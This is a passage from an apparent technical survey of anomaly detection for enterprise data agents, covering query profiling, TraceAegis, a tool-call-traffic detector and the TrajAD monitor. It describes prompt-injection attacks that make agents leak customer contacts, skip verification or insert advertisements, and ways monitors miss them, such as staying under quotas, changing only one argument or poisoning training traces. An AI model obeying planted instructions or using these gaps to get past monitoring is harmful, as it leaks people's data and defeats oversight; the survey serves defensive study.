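Both studies assume that the log identifies who is asking. If a data agent connects through one shared account, every query has the same label. A classifier trained on that log can predict only one role, so it can never find a mismatch. Clustering instead causes false alarms. If the clusters match departments and sales staff ask half of the questions, the detector assigns the shared account to the sales cluster and flags the other half.

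The six-agent study by Wang and colleagues describes a query that such a profile would miss. A user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table, and the agent opens a restricted table of taxpayers' personal details. Tax officials might read that table through the same account every day, so the query would fit the account's normal pattern even though this user isn't allowed to make it.

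A company can fix the labels by passing the user's identity along with each request. Databricks' *How do we detect anomalous or malicious agent behavior in production?* recommends creating a trace ID where a request enters the agent and passing it through the tool calls, so that investigators can match the agent's trace to the audit entries for the data. If the company also stores the user's name with that ID, it can build profiles for users or departments. The recommendation comes from a vendor describing its own product, without test results. The ID has to come from the software that logs the user in, because if the model could write it, planted text could lead the model to change it, much as forged claims to wider access fooled the open-source agents.

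Kamra and colleagues expected individual profiles to fit very active users too closely, causing false alarms, and to be too general for occasional users, causing missed anomalies. A data agent attracts many occasional users because it doesn't require them to know SQL, so department profiles are probably the better starting point.

A user's name also doesn't show whose instructions the agent followed. When a hidden instruction in the account notes triggers a query, the log still records it under the honest analyst's name. Profiling the agent itself may help if it has one narrow job. An agent that only processes invoices resembles the applications in Kamra's test, and a payroll query from it would be suspicious whoever was using it. A general-purpose data agent has no comparably narrow profile.

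### Queries written by a model

A profile is useful only if normal work repeats itself. But people use data agents to ask new questions, and the agent explores the database to find an answer. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) labelled 44 traces of OpenAI's o3 model working on tasks that each required two databases. The average trace contained 12.7 SQL queries, of which about seven explored tables or columns and only 1.3 attempted the whole answer.

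*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) also describes this habit, in which agents send bursts of tiny queries that each touch new columns or tables. A detector that flags unfamiliar tables would treat much of this as suspicious. At Kamra's best false positive rate of 17.1% per query, a harmless session of 13 queries would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Errors within a session probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but it would still be far too high.

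The agent's queries can also change while employees keep asking the same questions. When Liu and colleagues gave the model expert hints about where to find the data, the average number of queries fell from 12.7 to 10.4, and attempts at part of a query fell by 37%. A company that improves its table descriptions or switches to another model may therefore have to rebuild its baseline.

Queries also vary in wording. Mathew and colleagues show that adding `AND product_name IS NOT NULL` to a query changes its record but not its result, provided that every product has a name. A detector can't translate all equivalent queries into one standard form, because deciding whether two queries are equivalent is computationally hard and, for some kinds of query, impossible in general. *LLM and Agent-Driven Data Analysis* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write a query, run it and rewrite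 it until it works, so one question can leave several versions of a query in the log.

The variation may be smaller than it looks, though. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that a few hundred templates cover the vast majority of the queries that models write, although it notes that queries with different templates can return the same result. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt each task in a set of database questions 50 times and examined the query plans, which are the steps a database follows to run a query. The distinct parts of those plans often made up less than 10% to 20% of the total, so profiling plans might remove some of the noise. But the researchers, who wanted to save computation, compared repeated attempts at the same task, so the result doesn't establish how similar the plans for different questions are.

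MITRE's *Suspicious Database Access and Dump Activity Across Environments (T1213.006)*, a guide for security teams, lists new query templates among the signs of suspicious exports. This sign is weaker with a data agent, because a legitimate question can also produce a new template. The same model also writes the SQL for a thief's requests, so those queries can match familiar templates.

The closest recent work, *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025), uses language models to score how unusual a query is. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested query profiles on SQL written by a data agent, so neither Kamra's error rates nor Mathew's are a reliable forecast of the error rates on an agent's queries.

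### Features that survive rewriting

Some features, such as the tables that supply the answer and the number of rows returned, should be more stable because they depend less on how the model writes the SQL. The tables are useful only if the detector separates them from those the agent opened only while exploring. Equivalent queries return the same rows, but the number of rows the database reads can vary with the query plan. A query for the northern total may read thousands of orders to return one number.

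Column sensitivity also remains usable, because an administrator assigns it. Kamra's records don't distinguish columns by sensitivity, so a query that adds customers' phone numbers looks no more serious than one that adds order dates. A detector could give phone numbers more weight, so that a new question about them would cause more alarm than one about order dates. This weighting depends on complete sensitivity labels, and it misses restricted facts that a user infers from unrestricted columns.

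These features are still weak if the detector checks queries one at a time. Such a detector would also miss the departing analyst's fifty queries of 1,000 rows, which got around the row cap. Each query returns an ordinary number of rows, and if they differ only in the range of customer numbers, they all have the same record. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, finds that existing real-time detectors flag access to unusual tables and columns but miss increases in how much data a user retrieves or how often. The thesis proposes tracking users' actions over time.

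### Totals per session and per user

A session total would catch the fifty queries if they all ran in one session. The total should count distinct customers, because an agent that retries a query may read the same 1,000 rows several times. If the analyst spreads the copying over several sessions, the company needs a total for each user across days or weeks.

Adding up days helps because theft accumulates faster than ordinary variation. Suppose an analyst normally looks up 300 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 200, and begins copying 100 more. If the days are independent, the excess after $n$ days, measured in standard deviations of the total, is

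$$\frac{100\,n}{200\sqrt{n}} = 0.5\sqrt{n}$$

On the first day the excess is half a standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice. It reaches three standard deviations after 36 days, by which time the analyst has copied 3,600 customers. An analyst who copies only 50 a day reaches that point after 144 days, with 7,200 customers, so a slower thief can take more before being detected. This calculation assumes that the baseline doesn't absorb the extra lookups.

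Fixed quotas have a similar weakness because users can stay just below them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests treating repeated use just under a quota as a warning sign. It also suggests comparing the prompts within a session, since a long series of nearly identical prompts may mean that someone is extracting a document piece by piece. Its example is an attacker who sends 10,000 slightly different prompts to recover a confidential tax audit. Comparing prompts instead of SQL avoids counting the agent's own retries, but it fails if the user states one broad goal and leaves the agent to plan the queries.

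Totals also miss leaks that need very little data. The two average-salary queries that revealed one person's pay returned only two numbers in total. Sallam and Bertino (2018) say in *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases* that anomaly detection misses insiders who combine the results of several queries. Wang and colleagues conclude that a data agent needs controls that track everything a session has disclosed.

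The model itself cannot reliably replace such controls. When Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT with three other models, attempts to rebuild protected records succeeded in 4% to 8% of tests when the attacker stated the goal and let the agent choose the queries, and in 16% to 32% when the attacker chose the queries one by one. A model may refuse a request that states the whole goal, but it has little reason to refuse each query on its own.

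## TraceAegis: learning the normal order of tool calls

A profile of database queries covers only one of the systems that a data agent uses. Suppose the instruction planted in the account notes makes the sales agent look up customer contacts and email them to an outsider. The lookup and the email may each look ordinary, but they don't belong together in a session about quarterly sales. A detector has to compare whole sequences of tool calls to catch this.

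Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, present a detector of this kind from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group. It learns from the traces of normal sessions. A new trace $P$ counts as normal only if it passes a structural check on the order of the calls and a semantic check on their content:

$$\mathrm{Normal}(P) = \mathrm{Struc}(P) \wedge \mathrm{Sem}(P)$$

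Both checks use only what a tool gateway can record, so a company can use the method on an agent whose prompts and reasoning it can't see, such as one from another firm.

### Assigning tools to levels

One of the agents in the study handles purchase requests for a simulated car manufacturer. Suppose an employee asks it for ten laptops and the agent leaves this trace:

| Call | What the tool does | Input | Response |
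|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the responsible division | Laptop | Equipment |
| 2 | Classifies the budget | 15,000 | Small |
| 3 | Finds the purchasing routes for small budgets | Two ways of buying | Spot purchase, framework order |
| 4 | Submits a spot purchase | Six laptops | Request number and status |
| 5 | Submits a framework order | Four laptops | Request number and status |

The tools follow the study's design, but the amounts and the framework order are illustrative.

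TraceAegis gives each tool a level, with level 1 at the top. A tool $v$ starts at its earliest position in any normal trace:

$$L(v) = \min_i \mathrm{pos}_i(v)$$

Here $\mathrm{pos}_i(v)$ is the position of tool $v$ in trace $i$. In the laptop trace, the spot purchase is at position 4 and the framework order is at position 5. If the agent submitted the framework order before the spot purchase in another normal trace, both tools start at level 4, and TraceAegis treats them as independent steps that can run in either order.

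The algorithm then removes conflicts. Within a trace, each tool's level must be the same as the previous tool's or one higher. If a level-2 tool follows a level-3 tool, for example, the algorithm changes the 3 to a 2. Each change can create a conflict in other traces that contain the same tool, so the algorithm repeats the process until no levels change.

### Turning traces into rules

Next, TraceAegis splits each trace wherever neighbouring tools share a level. The laptop trace becomes two units. Both start with the division, the budget and the route, but one ends with the spot purchase and the other with the framework order. Units recur more often than whole traces do. For example, an agent can submit three orders in six different sequences, but all six produce the same three units.

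A language model reads each unit and records what the agent did and a set of conditions for each call. For the spot purchase, the conditions might be that the item is a laptop, the budget is small and spot purchase is an allowed route. The model then merges the conditions of all units with the same sequence of tools. If other employees bought scanners the same way, the merged rule covers both laptops and scanners.

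The merging prompt tells the model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers, so one odd purchase has less effect on the rule. Removing outliers could also cause false alarms, because the rule may omit an item that the company buys only once a year.

### Checking a normal and an abnormal purchase

Suppose another employee requests a spot purchase of twenty scanners within the small budget. The agent finds the division, classifies the budget, finds the route and submits the order. These calls match a unit TraceAegis has already learned, and that unit's conditions include scanners, so the trace passes both checks.

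In an abnormal example from the benchmark, a user wants a "Supplier Audit Service" and tells the agent to use the equipment division's tools, even though audits belong to the service division. The agent can still make the same sequence of calls as it would for a laptop, so the trace passes the structural check. It fails the semantic check because a supplier audit doesn't match the items in the rule.

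The structural check would catch a cruder attack, such as an instruction in a tool's response to submit an order immediately. The agent might then skip the budget and route steps. No normal unit has that sequence, so TraceAegis would flag the trace without comparing its content with any rule.

The semantic check is fairly lenient. Two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort". A missing value matches anything, and extra items don't count against a trace. Every set in the unit has to match, but the check may still be too lenient for a data agent, because a query for order totals and customers' phone numbers would match a condition that mentions only order totals.

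### Results on two simulated agents

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the procurement agent and on a clinic agent that recommends departments based on a patient's symptoms. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. In a real company, many of these would be mistakes rather than attacks.

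The study compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the traces alone. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of abnormal traces that the detector catches.

| Detector | Clinic F1 | Procurement F1 | Procurement: unfamiliar sequences caught | Procurement: wrong content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.865 | 0.648 | 134 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
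| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.948 | 0.936 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.850 | 0.842 | 143 of 150 | 84 of 150 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

On the procurement agent, most of the improvement was on traces with the wrong content. A general-purpose model has no information about which division of this company buys supplier audits, but the normal traces do. The description of the comparison doesn't mention giving any normal traces to the models that worked alone, so some of TraceAegis's advantage may come from having examples rather than from how it organises them.

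The level structure does matter once the system writes rules. When the researchers removed it in the clinic test, F1 with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, far below the model's score without any rules. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 0.965 to 0.756. In one example, the version without levels merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule that omitted some symptoms and the oncology visit.

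With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the behavioural rules but keeping the levels reduced F1 only to 0.892. That version still caught 92% of the abnormal traces, although half of them had familiar sequences that an order check alone should let through. The model was probably still judging the content in some other way, so the result doesn't show how well the structural check works alone.

Trace length may also have made the clinic test easier. Traces with the wrong content averaged 6.6 calls, compared with 4.7 for normal ones. A longer trace can split into more units, and one mismatch is enough to flag the whole trace.

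### The false positive rate behind the scores

Liu and colleagues don't report a false positive rate or say how many normal traces the test included, but the published scores are enough to work out both. With GPT-OSS-120B on the procurement agent, TraceAegis caught 280 of the 300 abnormal traces, and its precision was 0.940. The number of false alarms was therefore

$$\frac{280}{0.940} - 280 \approx 18$$

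If the test included $N$ normal traces, TraceAegis classified $280 + N - 18$ of the $300 + N$ traces correctly. The published accuracy is 0.937, so

$$\frac{262 + N}{300 + N} = 0.937 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 300$$

Eighteen false alarms in 300 normal traces is a false positive rate of 6%, but with so few traces the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. If the test had included all 1,300 normal traces, accuracy would have been about 97.6%. Abbasi and colleagues also put the share of attacks in this test at about 50%. The same calculation for the clinic agent gives 23 false alarms, or 7.7%.

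If one purchase request in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.5% of the alarms would be real. A department with 1,000 requests a week would have roughly sixty false alarms and one attack. One person could review that many traces, so TraceAegis might be useful for flagging requests to investigate. Automatic blocking would be much harder to justify, because it would stop about one legitimate purchase in seventeen.

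The F1 scores don't show the trade-off between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. The table applies the rates from the procurement test to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| Detector | F1 in the test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.648 | 49 | About 2,300 | 2.1% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.936 | 93 | About 6,000 | 1.5% |
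| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.922 | 86 | About 1,000 | 8% |

TraceAegis catches nearly twice as many attacks as GPT-OSS-120B alone, but it also raises more than twice as many false alarms. A company that chose by F1 would run TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B rather than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and would catch seven more attacks but get six times as many false alarms. Gemini's estimated false-alarm rate is based on only three false alarms in the test, so the true rate could easily be two or three times as high. These projections also depend on real attacks resembling the test's even mix of unfamiliar sequences and wrong content.

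### A red-team exercise in a company

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. In a red-team exercise, testers played the attacker and tried to change the agent's behaviour inside an isolated environment. The agent normally works in five stages: it collects context, prepares it, retrieves and analyses code, runs the code to verify the results, and writes a report.

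The testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent retrieved the file, the instructions changed its local settings and made it write the report before verifying the results. In another version, the testers replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. The exercise also revealed 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses, including one that told the agent to run a "security check" that captured sensitive user information.

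This is useful evidence because the target was a production agent and the attacks contained few obviously suspicious words. But the 140 cases came from only two general attack designs, so they don't establish a 94% detection rate for new designs. The paper calls the 94.3% figure accuracy, though it is the share of planted anomalies detected. The paper gives no false positive rate for the exercise, so the company's likely review workload is unknown.

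### Fixed workflows and open-ended analysis

All three agents follow largely fixed workflows. The procurement agent has to find the division before it can classify the budget, and the vulnerability agent begins and ends with documents. A sales analyst's agent has no such sequence. It may query the orders and then search the account notes, or search the notes first to decide which orders to examine.

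Even the same request can produce different sequences of tool calls. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The sequences of tool names from repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.89 for clearly specified tasks and 0.79 for ambiguous ones, where 1 means identical. About 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two calls. Early differences are awkward for TraceAegis because later calls belong to units that begin with those first steps. A data agent's traces will probably vary even more, since employees ask different questions.

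An unusual sequence can still be a sign of a problem. In Yagubyan's tests, the agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their sequences were consistent and 61.2% where they varied more. But the tests link variation to failed tasks rather than attacks, and a detector that flags both failures and attacks will send many ordinary failures to the security team.

A test on more varied work suggests that false alarms can be a serious problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, ran TraceAegis on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. TraceAegis reduced the average attack success rate from 26–39%, depending on the model, to 1.9–2.8%. But it also wrongly intervened in 34–36% of the 97 harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, completion of harmless tasks fell from 78% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues were comparing TraceAegis with their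 own defence, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, they plausibly attribute the false alarms to uncommon branches and optional calls in legitimate tasks, which look like deviations.

Some attacks don't change the order of tool calls, so a check on that order can't detect them. In one example, hotel reviews read by an AI travel agent contained a hidden instruction to recommend a particular hotel. Without a defence, the agent made the expected searches, compared prices correctly and added the advertisement to its final answer.

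An open-ended agent can also make TraceAegis too permissive. Suppose the sales agent queries the database, searches the account notes and queries the database again. Each tool can have only one level, and level numbers can't decrease along a trace, so the algorithm has to put the query tool and the notes search on the same level. If the agent emails a colleague between two queries in another legitimate session, the email tool goes on that level too. Each tool then becomes a separate unit, and the structural check accepts the three tools in any order. If the planted instruction makes the agent look up contacts and email them to an outsider, those calls would pass the check. This follows from the published algorithm, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such an agent.

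Later work is explicitly limited to structured workflows. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a firewall that turns traces verified as harmless into a map of which tool call may follow which, with limits on the arguments. It checks each call inline, which adds 2.2 milliseconds. In tests on three structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.6% on average across all five scenarios. The firewall caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. Replacing an argument with a synonym got past the limits 18% of the time, so Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need exact lists of permitted values.

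Like a query profile, this kind of detector probably suits only agents with one narrow job, and each workflow would still need its own profile. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis is limited by its need for labelled templates for each scenario.

### Why a bad training trace stays accepted

TraceAegis can extend its profile as it receives more normal traces. Liu and colleagues specify that new data may add relations between tools but may not invalidate those already learned. If $R(A)$ is the set of relations learned from a collection of traces $A$, and the company later adds a collection $B$, then

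$$R(A) \subseteq R(A \cup B)$$

The rule makes sense if every training trace is normal. A rare but legitimate route doesn't become suspicious just because the agent takes another route in the next thousand sessions.

A bad trace can stay in the profile for the same reason. This is an inference from the rule and the published algorithm, because the researchers didn't test contaminated training data. If the training traces for the vulnerability agent included one in which it wrote the report before verifying the results, the two steps would share a level, and the structural check would accept them in either order. Adding more correct traces wouldn't restore the original requirement, because the algorithm can lower a tool's level number but never raise it.

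A single trace can do more damage if it begins with a step that normally comes late. Suppose the procurement agent once submitted a spot purchase before doing anything else. The submission tool would move to level 1, and so would every tool that normally comes before it on that route. The structural check would then accept those tools in any order, or with steps missing. The instruction to remove outliers from the merged conditions wouldn't correct the levels, because TraceAegis assigns them before the language model writes any rules.

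Such a trace could enter the training data even if no attacker is trying to change the profile. If one session in 1,000 is bad and a company trains on 1,000 unchecked sessions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is bad. The profile can also become outdated. If the company used to let employees buy supplies without a budget check and later made the check compulsory, a profile built from the old traces would still accept purchases without it.

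To correct the profile, someone would have to find the bad or outdated trace, remove it and rebuild the levels from the remaining traces. The detector won't flag that trace, because it treats the sequence as normal. A company would therefore have to review unusual traces before they enter the profile and keep the original traces so it can rebuild the profile later.

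## What a detector can learn from tool-call records

A company could train one detector on labelled harmless and attacked sessions from many tasks, instead of building a separate profile for every workflow. Sultan Zavrak tested this approach on MCP traffic in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) to find out which parts of the record reveal an attack. Like TraceAegis, the detector reads only tool names, arguments and responses, but it needs examples of attacks to learn from.

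### Metadata, content and the session graph

Suppose the sales agent follows the instruction planted in the account notes and emails the customer contacts to an outsider. Zavrak describes this kind of tool call in two ways.

The metadata features are the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. A hash is a number computed from a text so that even a small change to the text gives an unrelated number. If an attacker replaces a colleague's address with an outside one, the hash might change from 0.31 to 0.87, but replacing it with another colleague's address could change the hash just as much. The hash therefore helps a detector recognise exact repeats but little else.

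The content features are two sentence embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. A small language model computes each embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An email about quarterly sales and an email full of telephone numbers should therefore get quite different lists.

The detector then has to combine the calls into a description of the session. Zavrak represents each session as a graph with one node per call. Links connect consecutive calls, and also calls where the later one appears to reuse data from the earlier one, for instance when a word from the start of one response turns up in another call's arguments. A graph neural network updates each call's description with information from the calls linked to it. It then takes the average and the maximum of every feature across the session:

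$$z = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,;\ \max_i h_i\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls and $h_i$ is the description of call $i$. The maximum is useful because one odd call among twelve barely changes the average.

The simpler detectors in the study don't use the graph. They take the average and maximum of the embeddings, which discards the order of the calls. One of them is XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees.

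### Results on RAS-Eval

The main test data come from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), which contains 80 tasks involving tools such as calendars, files and databases, and 3,802 attacks on those tasks. Each attack replaces a tool's arguments, its response or both. Zavrak removed sessions without tool calls, which left 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. Zavrak then trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the other 20%.

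The graph model had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata alone and 0.917 with content. Zavrak attributes the 0.640 to two different graph models in different parts of the paper, but AUROC is at least 0.25 higher with content in either case. The table compares detectors that read content.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
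| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

The links between calls added little, and XGBoost, which had no information about the order of calls, beat the graph model. Most of the attacks in RAS-Eval change what a call contains rather than which tools the agent calls, so TraceAegis's order check could still be useful.

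XGBoost and random forest have almost the same AUROC, but at the study's thresholds random forest raises nearly three times as many false alarms. If one in 1,000 sessions were an attack, about 1.3% of XGBoost's alarms would be real, compared with 0.5% of random forest's. Each test contained only about 120 harmless sessions, so XGBoost's 7.1% false-alarm rate corresponds to eight or nine false alarms.

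### Attacks that change only an argument

In one run, the graph model caught 86.9% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, and 81.8% of those that changed only responses. It caught 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file path with another moves the embedding only slightly, often no further than normal variation does. This is a problem for a data agent, because an attack may change nothing but a customer number or email address.

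RAS-Eval contains few attacks of this kind because of how Fu and colleagues generated them. They wrote attacks on each tool's arguments and responses, then combined them in every possible way. A task with $n$ tools can therefore produce up to

$$2^{2n} - 1$$

attacks. With three tools that is 63, of which 49 change both arguments and responses. Across the whole dataset the share is about 82%. Zavrak calls this the most common type of attack in practice, but the percentage comes from the way the benchmark combines attacks and doesn't show what real attackers prefer. If attackers mostly changed single arguments, the graph model's overall detection rate could fall towards 37%.

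### Recognising the task instead of the attack

The uneven number of attacks per task also helps explain why Zavrak tested the detectors on unseen tasks. Eight models ran the tasks without attacks, so each task has up to eight harmless sessions, but the number of attacked sessions depends on how many tools the task needs. The example below uses the largest possible number of sessions for each of three invented tasks.

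| Task | Tools | Harmless sessions | Attacked sessions | Random split | Split by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether 3 p.m. is free | 1 | 8 | 3 | Training and test | Training |
| Find a file, search the web and set an alarm | 3 | 8 | 63 | Training and test | Training |
| Look up a customer and then their orders | 2 | 8 | 15 | Training and test | Test |

In a random split, a detector can learn from the tool names that nearly every session of the three-tool task is an attack. If it simply scores all of those sessions above all the calendar sessions, its AUROC on these two tasks is

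$$\frac{63}{66} \times \frac{8}{16} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.73$$

The first term is the probability that a random attack comes from the three-tool task and a random harmless session comes from the calendar task. The second term gives half credit for ties, which occur when both sessions come from the same task. The detector scores well above chance even though it can't distinguish attacks from harmless sessions within either task.

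When the data is split by task, the customer lookup appears only in the test set, so the detector cannot learn during training how often that task comes with an attack. Zavrak ran the same graph model on a random split and on a split by task. With metadata, AUROC was 0.898 on the random split and 0.640 on unseen tasks. With content, it was 0.992 and 0.891.

Classifiers of malicious prompts can perform worse on prompts from new sources than ordinary tests suggest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such classifiers on 18 collections of prompts. One had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each test used a collection that was absent from training. Several collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. But the gap persisted among collections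 that contained both, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close it.

The same shortcut may have helped XGBoost reach an AUROC of 0.986 on a mixture of datasets in which one source supplied 832 harmless sessions and no attacks. Zavrak acknowledges that a detector trained on this mixture may use clues to each session's source.

A random split can still be informative for an agent that processes the same few kinds of purchase every day, if the attack rate doesn't depend on the task. A data agent receives new questions all the time, so a test on unseen tasks better predicts how a detector would perform.

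### Shortcuts that a split by task leaves open

Even on unseen tasks, a detector may be recognising attack texts from its training data rather than attacks in general. Fu and colleagues reused 58 groups of attack templates across the 80 tasks, so the same attack text can appear in both training and unseen tasks. A real attacker would write a new text, but Zavrak reports no test on unseen attack texts.

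The choice of models creates another shortcut. All the attacked sessions come from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones come from eight. Suppose each model had produced an eighth of the harmless sessions. A detector that could recognise GLM-4-Flash's way of writing arguments, and labelled all its sessions attacks, would catch every attack with a false positive rate of 12.5% and an AUROC of about 0.94, higher than the graph model's.

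Zavrak found that metadata could not identify GLM-4-Flash, but notes that the content of the calls still might. XGBoost outperformed a hypothetical detector that recognizes only the model's style, so it probably learned something more. That could be real signs of tampering or just the repeated attack texts.

The detector also needs many labelled attacks. A graph model trained with 10% of the labels, or about 350 sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.944 with all of them. Roughly 300 of those 350 sessions were attacks, and few companies will have 300 confirmed attacks on their own agents. Training first on harmless sessions didn't help, giving an AUROC of 0.686 with the same 10% of labels. A company could produce the missing attacks in red-team exercises, but the detector might then learn the red team's habits.

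### ATBench, where a safe session can contain an attack

Zavrak's detectors did much worse on a second benchmark, *ATBench*. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated its 1,000 traces with a language model and had people check the labels. They also built pairs of safe and unsafe traces from the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly, for instance by ignoring a planted instruction.

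Suspicious text is therefore weaker evidence in ATBench than in RAS-Eval, where a session counts as attacked even if the attack failed. A random forest had the best AUROC, 0.784, catching 61.3% of the unsafe traces and flagging 21.1% of the safe ones. Zavrak attributes the limited performance to short sessions and subtle attacks, but the safe traces that contain a failed attack are another plausible reason.

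Large language models also made many errors. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe traces, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71.0% of the unsafe traces and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better. These results are not directly comparable with the random forest's, because it was trained on 70% of ATBench, while the language models had access to the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls.

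### When the monitor may not read the content

The content that improves detection is often the data a company most needs to protect. A data agent's arguments may name a patient or an employee, and its responses contain the rows themselves. Privacy rules may forbid the security team from reading either. Zavrak concedes that the metadata version may be the only option where a company restricts access to content.

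Metadata can probably detect anomalies in enterprise data better than an AUROC of 0.640 suggests, though. Zavrak used only three kinds of metadata, didn't report testing XGBoost on them, and got results that varied widely between runs. A database can also record the number of rows returned and the sensitivity of each column. The departing analyst's export would increase the row count, whereas many of the attacks in RAS-Eval barely change a call's outward form. Metadata may be good enough to detect bulk theft, but detecting a changed recipient or a false figure will usually require content.

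A company could compute the embeddings inside the tool gateway and then delete the text, so that no employee has to read it. But an embedding preserves meaning by design, so it would need much the same protection as the original data. Someone would also have to investigate the alarms, and it is hard to judge whether an email leaked customer data without reading the email.

Even with full access, this detector would miss much of what a data agent reads. Zavrak cuts each argument text and each response to 512 characters, or roughly 80 words. If a query returns 1,000 customers, the embedding covers only the first few, and it would miss a hidden instruction in the fortieth account note. The step that links calls by shared data also skips responses longer than 1,000 characters. The graph therefore wouldn't connect a long contact list to the email that sends it out unless the two calls were consecutive.

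### TrajAD and stopping an agent mid-session

The detector evaluates a session only after the last tool call, so it can't stop the email. Zavrak recommends it for audits and investigations. A check during the session has to work on an incomplete record and finish quickly.

Speed need not be an obstacle. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small model that compares a sequence of steps with the user's task in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The model flagged 86% of the attacks in RAS-Eval, but Advani included no harmless sessions from that benchmark. Without a false positive rate, the 86% is weak evidence that the model can distinguish attacks from harmless sessions, because a detector that flags anything unfamiliar could do just as well.

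*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that can halt the agent. The monitor is a four-billion-parameter language model that reads the task and all the steps so far, including the agent's reasoning, which a tool gateway usually can't record. It runs at a fixed interval, which could be after every step. If it finds an anomaly at step 5, it stops the agent before step 6 and identifies the step where the error began. The agent then returns to the state before the error and tries again.

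To train their detector, Liu and colleagues started with successful traces from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. They changed one step in each trace and had a language model continue from there. The changes made the agent fail, waste steps or carry on when it should have stopped. This produced 31,742 anomalous traces, which they paired with the same number of normal ones. The method also shows where each error is without manual labeling.

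On test traces from the same domains, TrajAD's average F1 for normal and anomalous traces was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It found the exact step and gave a matching description of the error 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. When embodied AI was left out of the training data, TrajAD's detection score on embodied AI traces was almost unchanged (83.1% against 83.8%), but the share of errors it located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The detection result suggests that detection carries over to new kinds of task, although the same procedure created the errors in every domain, and TrajAD may have learned to recognise that procedure's effects.

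These anomalies are mistakes by the agent, not attacks. If the sales agent collects the customer contacts and emails them out in two efficient steps, nothing fails and no step is wasted. TrajAD might still flag the email because it has nothing to do with the question about sales, but the study didn't test that. The study's examples of agents that carry on after finishing a task are closer to overreach, so TrajAD may be more useful for detecting that.

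The published scores also imply that TrajAD misjudged about one trace in six, in a test where half the traces were anomalous. That is a high error rate for a monitor that interrupts work, especially if it runs several times per session. The training traces were complete, so a harmless half-finished session may look like a failed one. Liu and colleagues report no experiment in which TrajAD halted a running agent, so its effect on task completion is unknown.

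TrajAD reads a step's result, so it can flag the email only after it has been sent. Halting before the next step doesn't undo that, and no rollback can recover the email. Retrying may not help either, because if the agent goes back and reads the same account note, it will find the same hidden instruction.

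## Detection in production at Google and Snowflake

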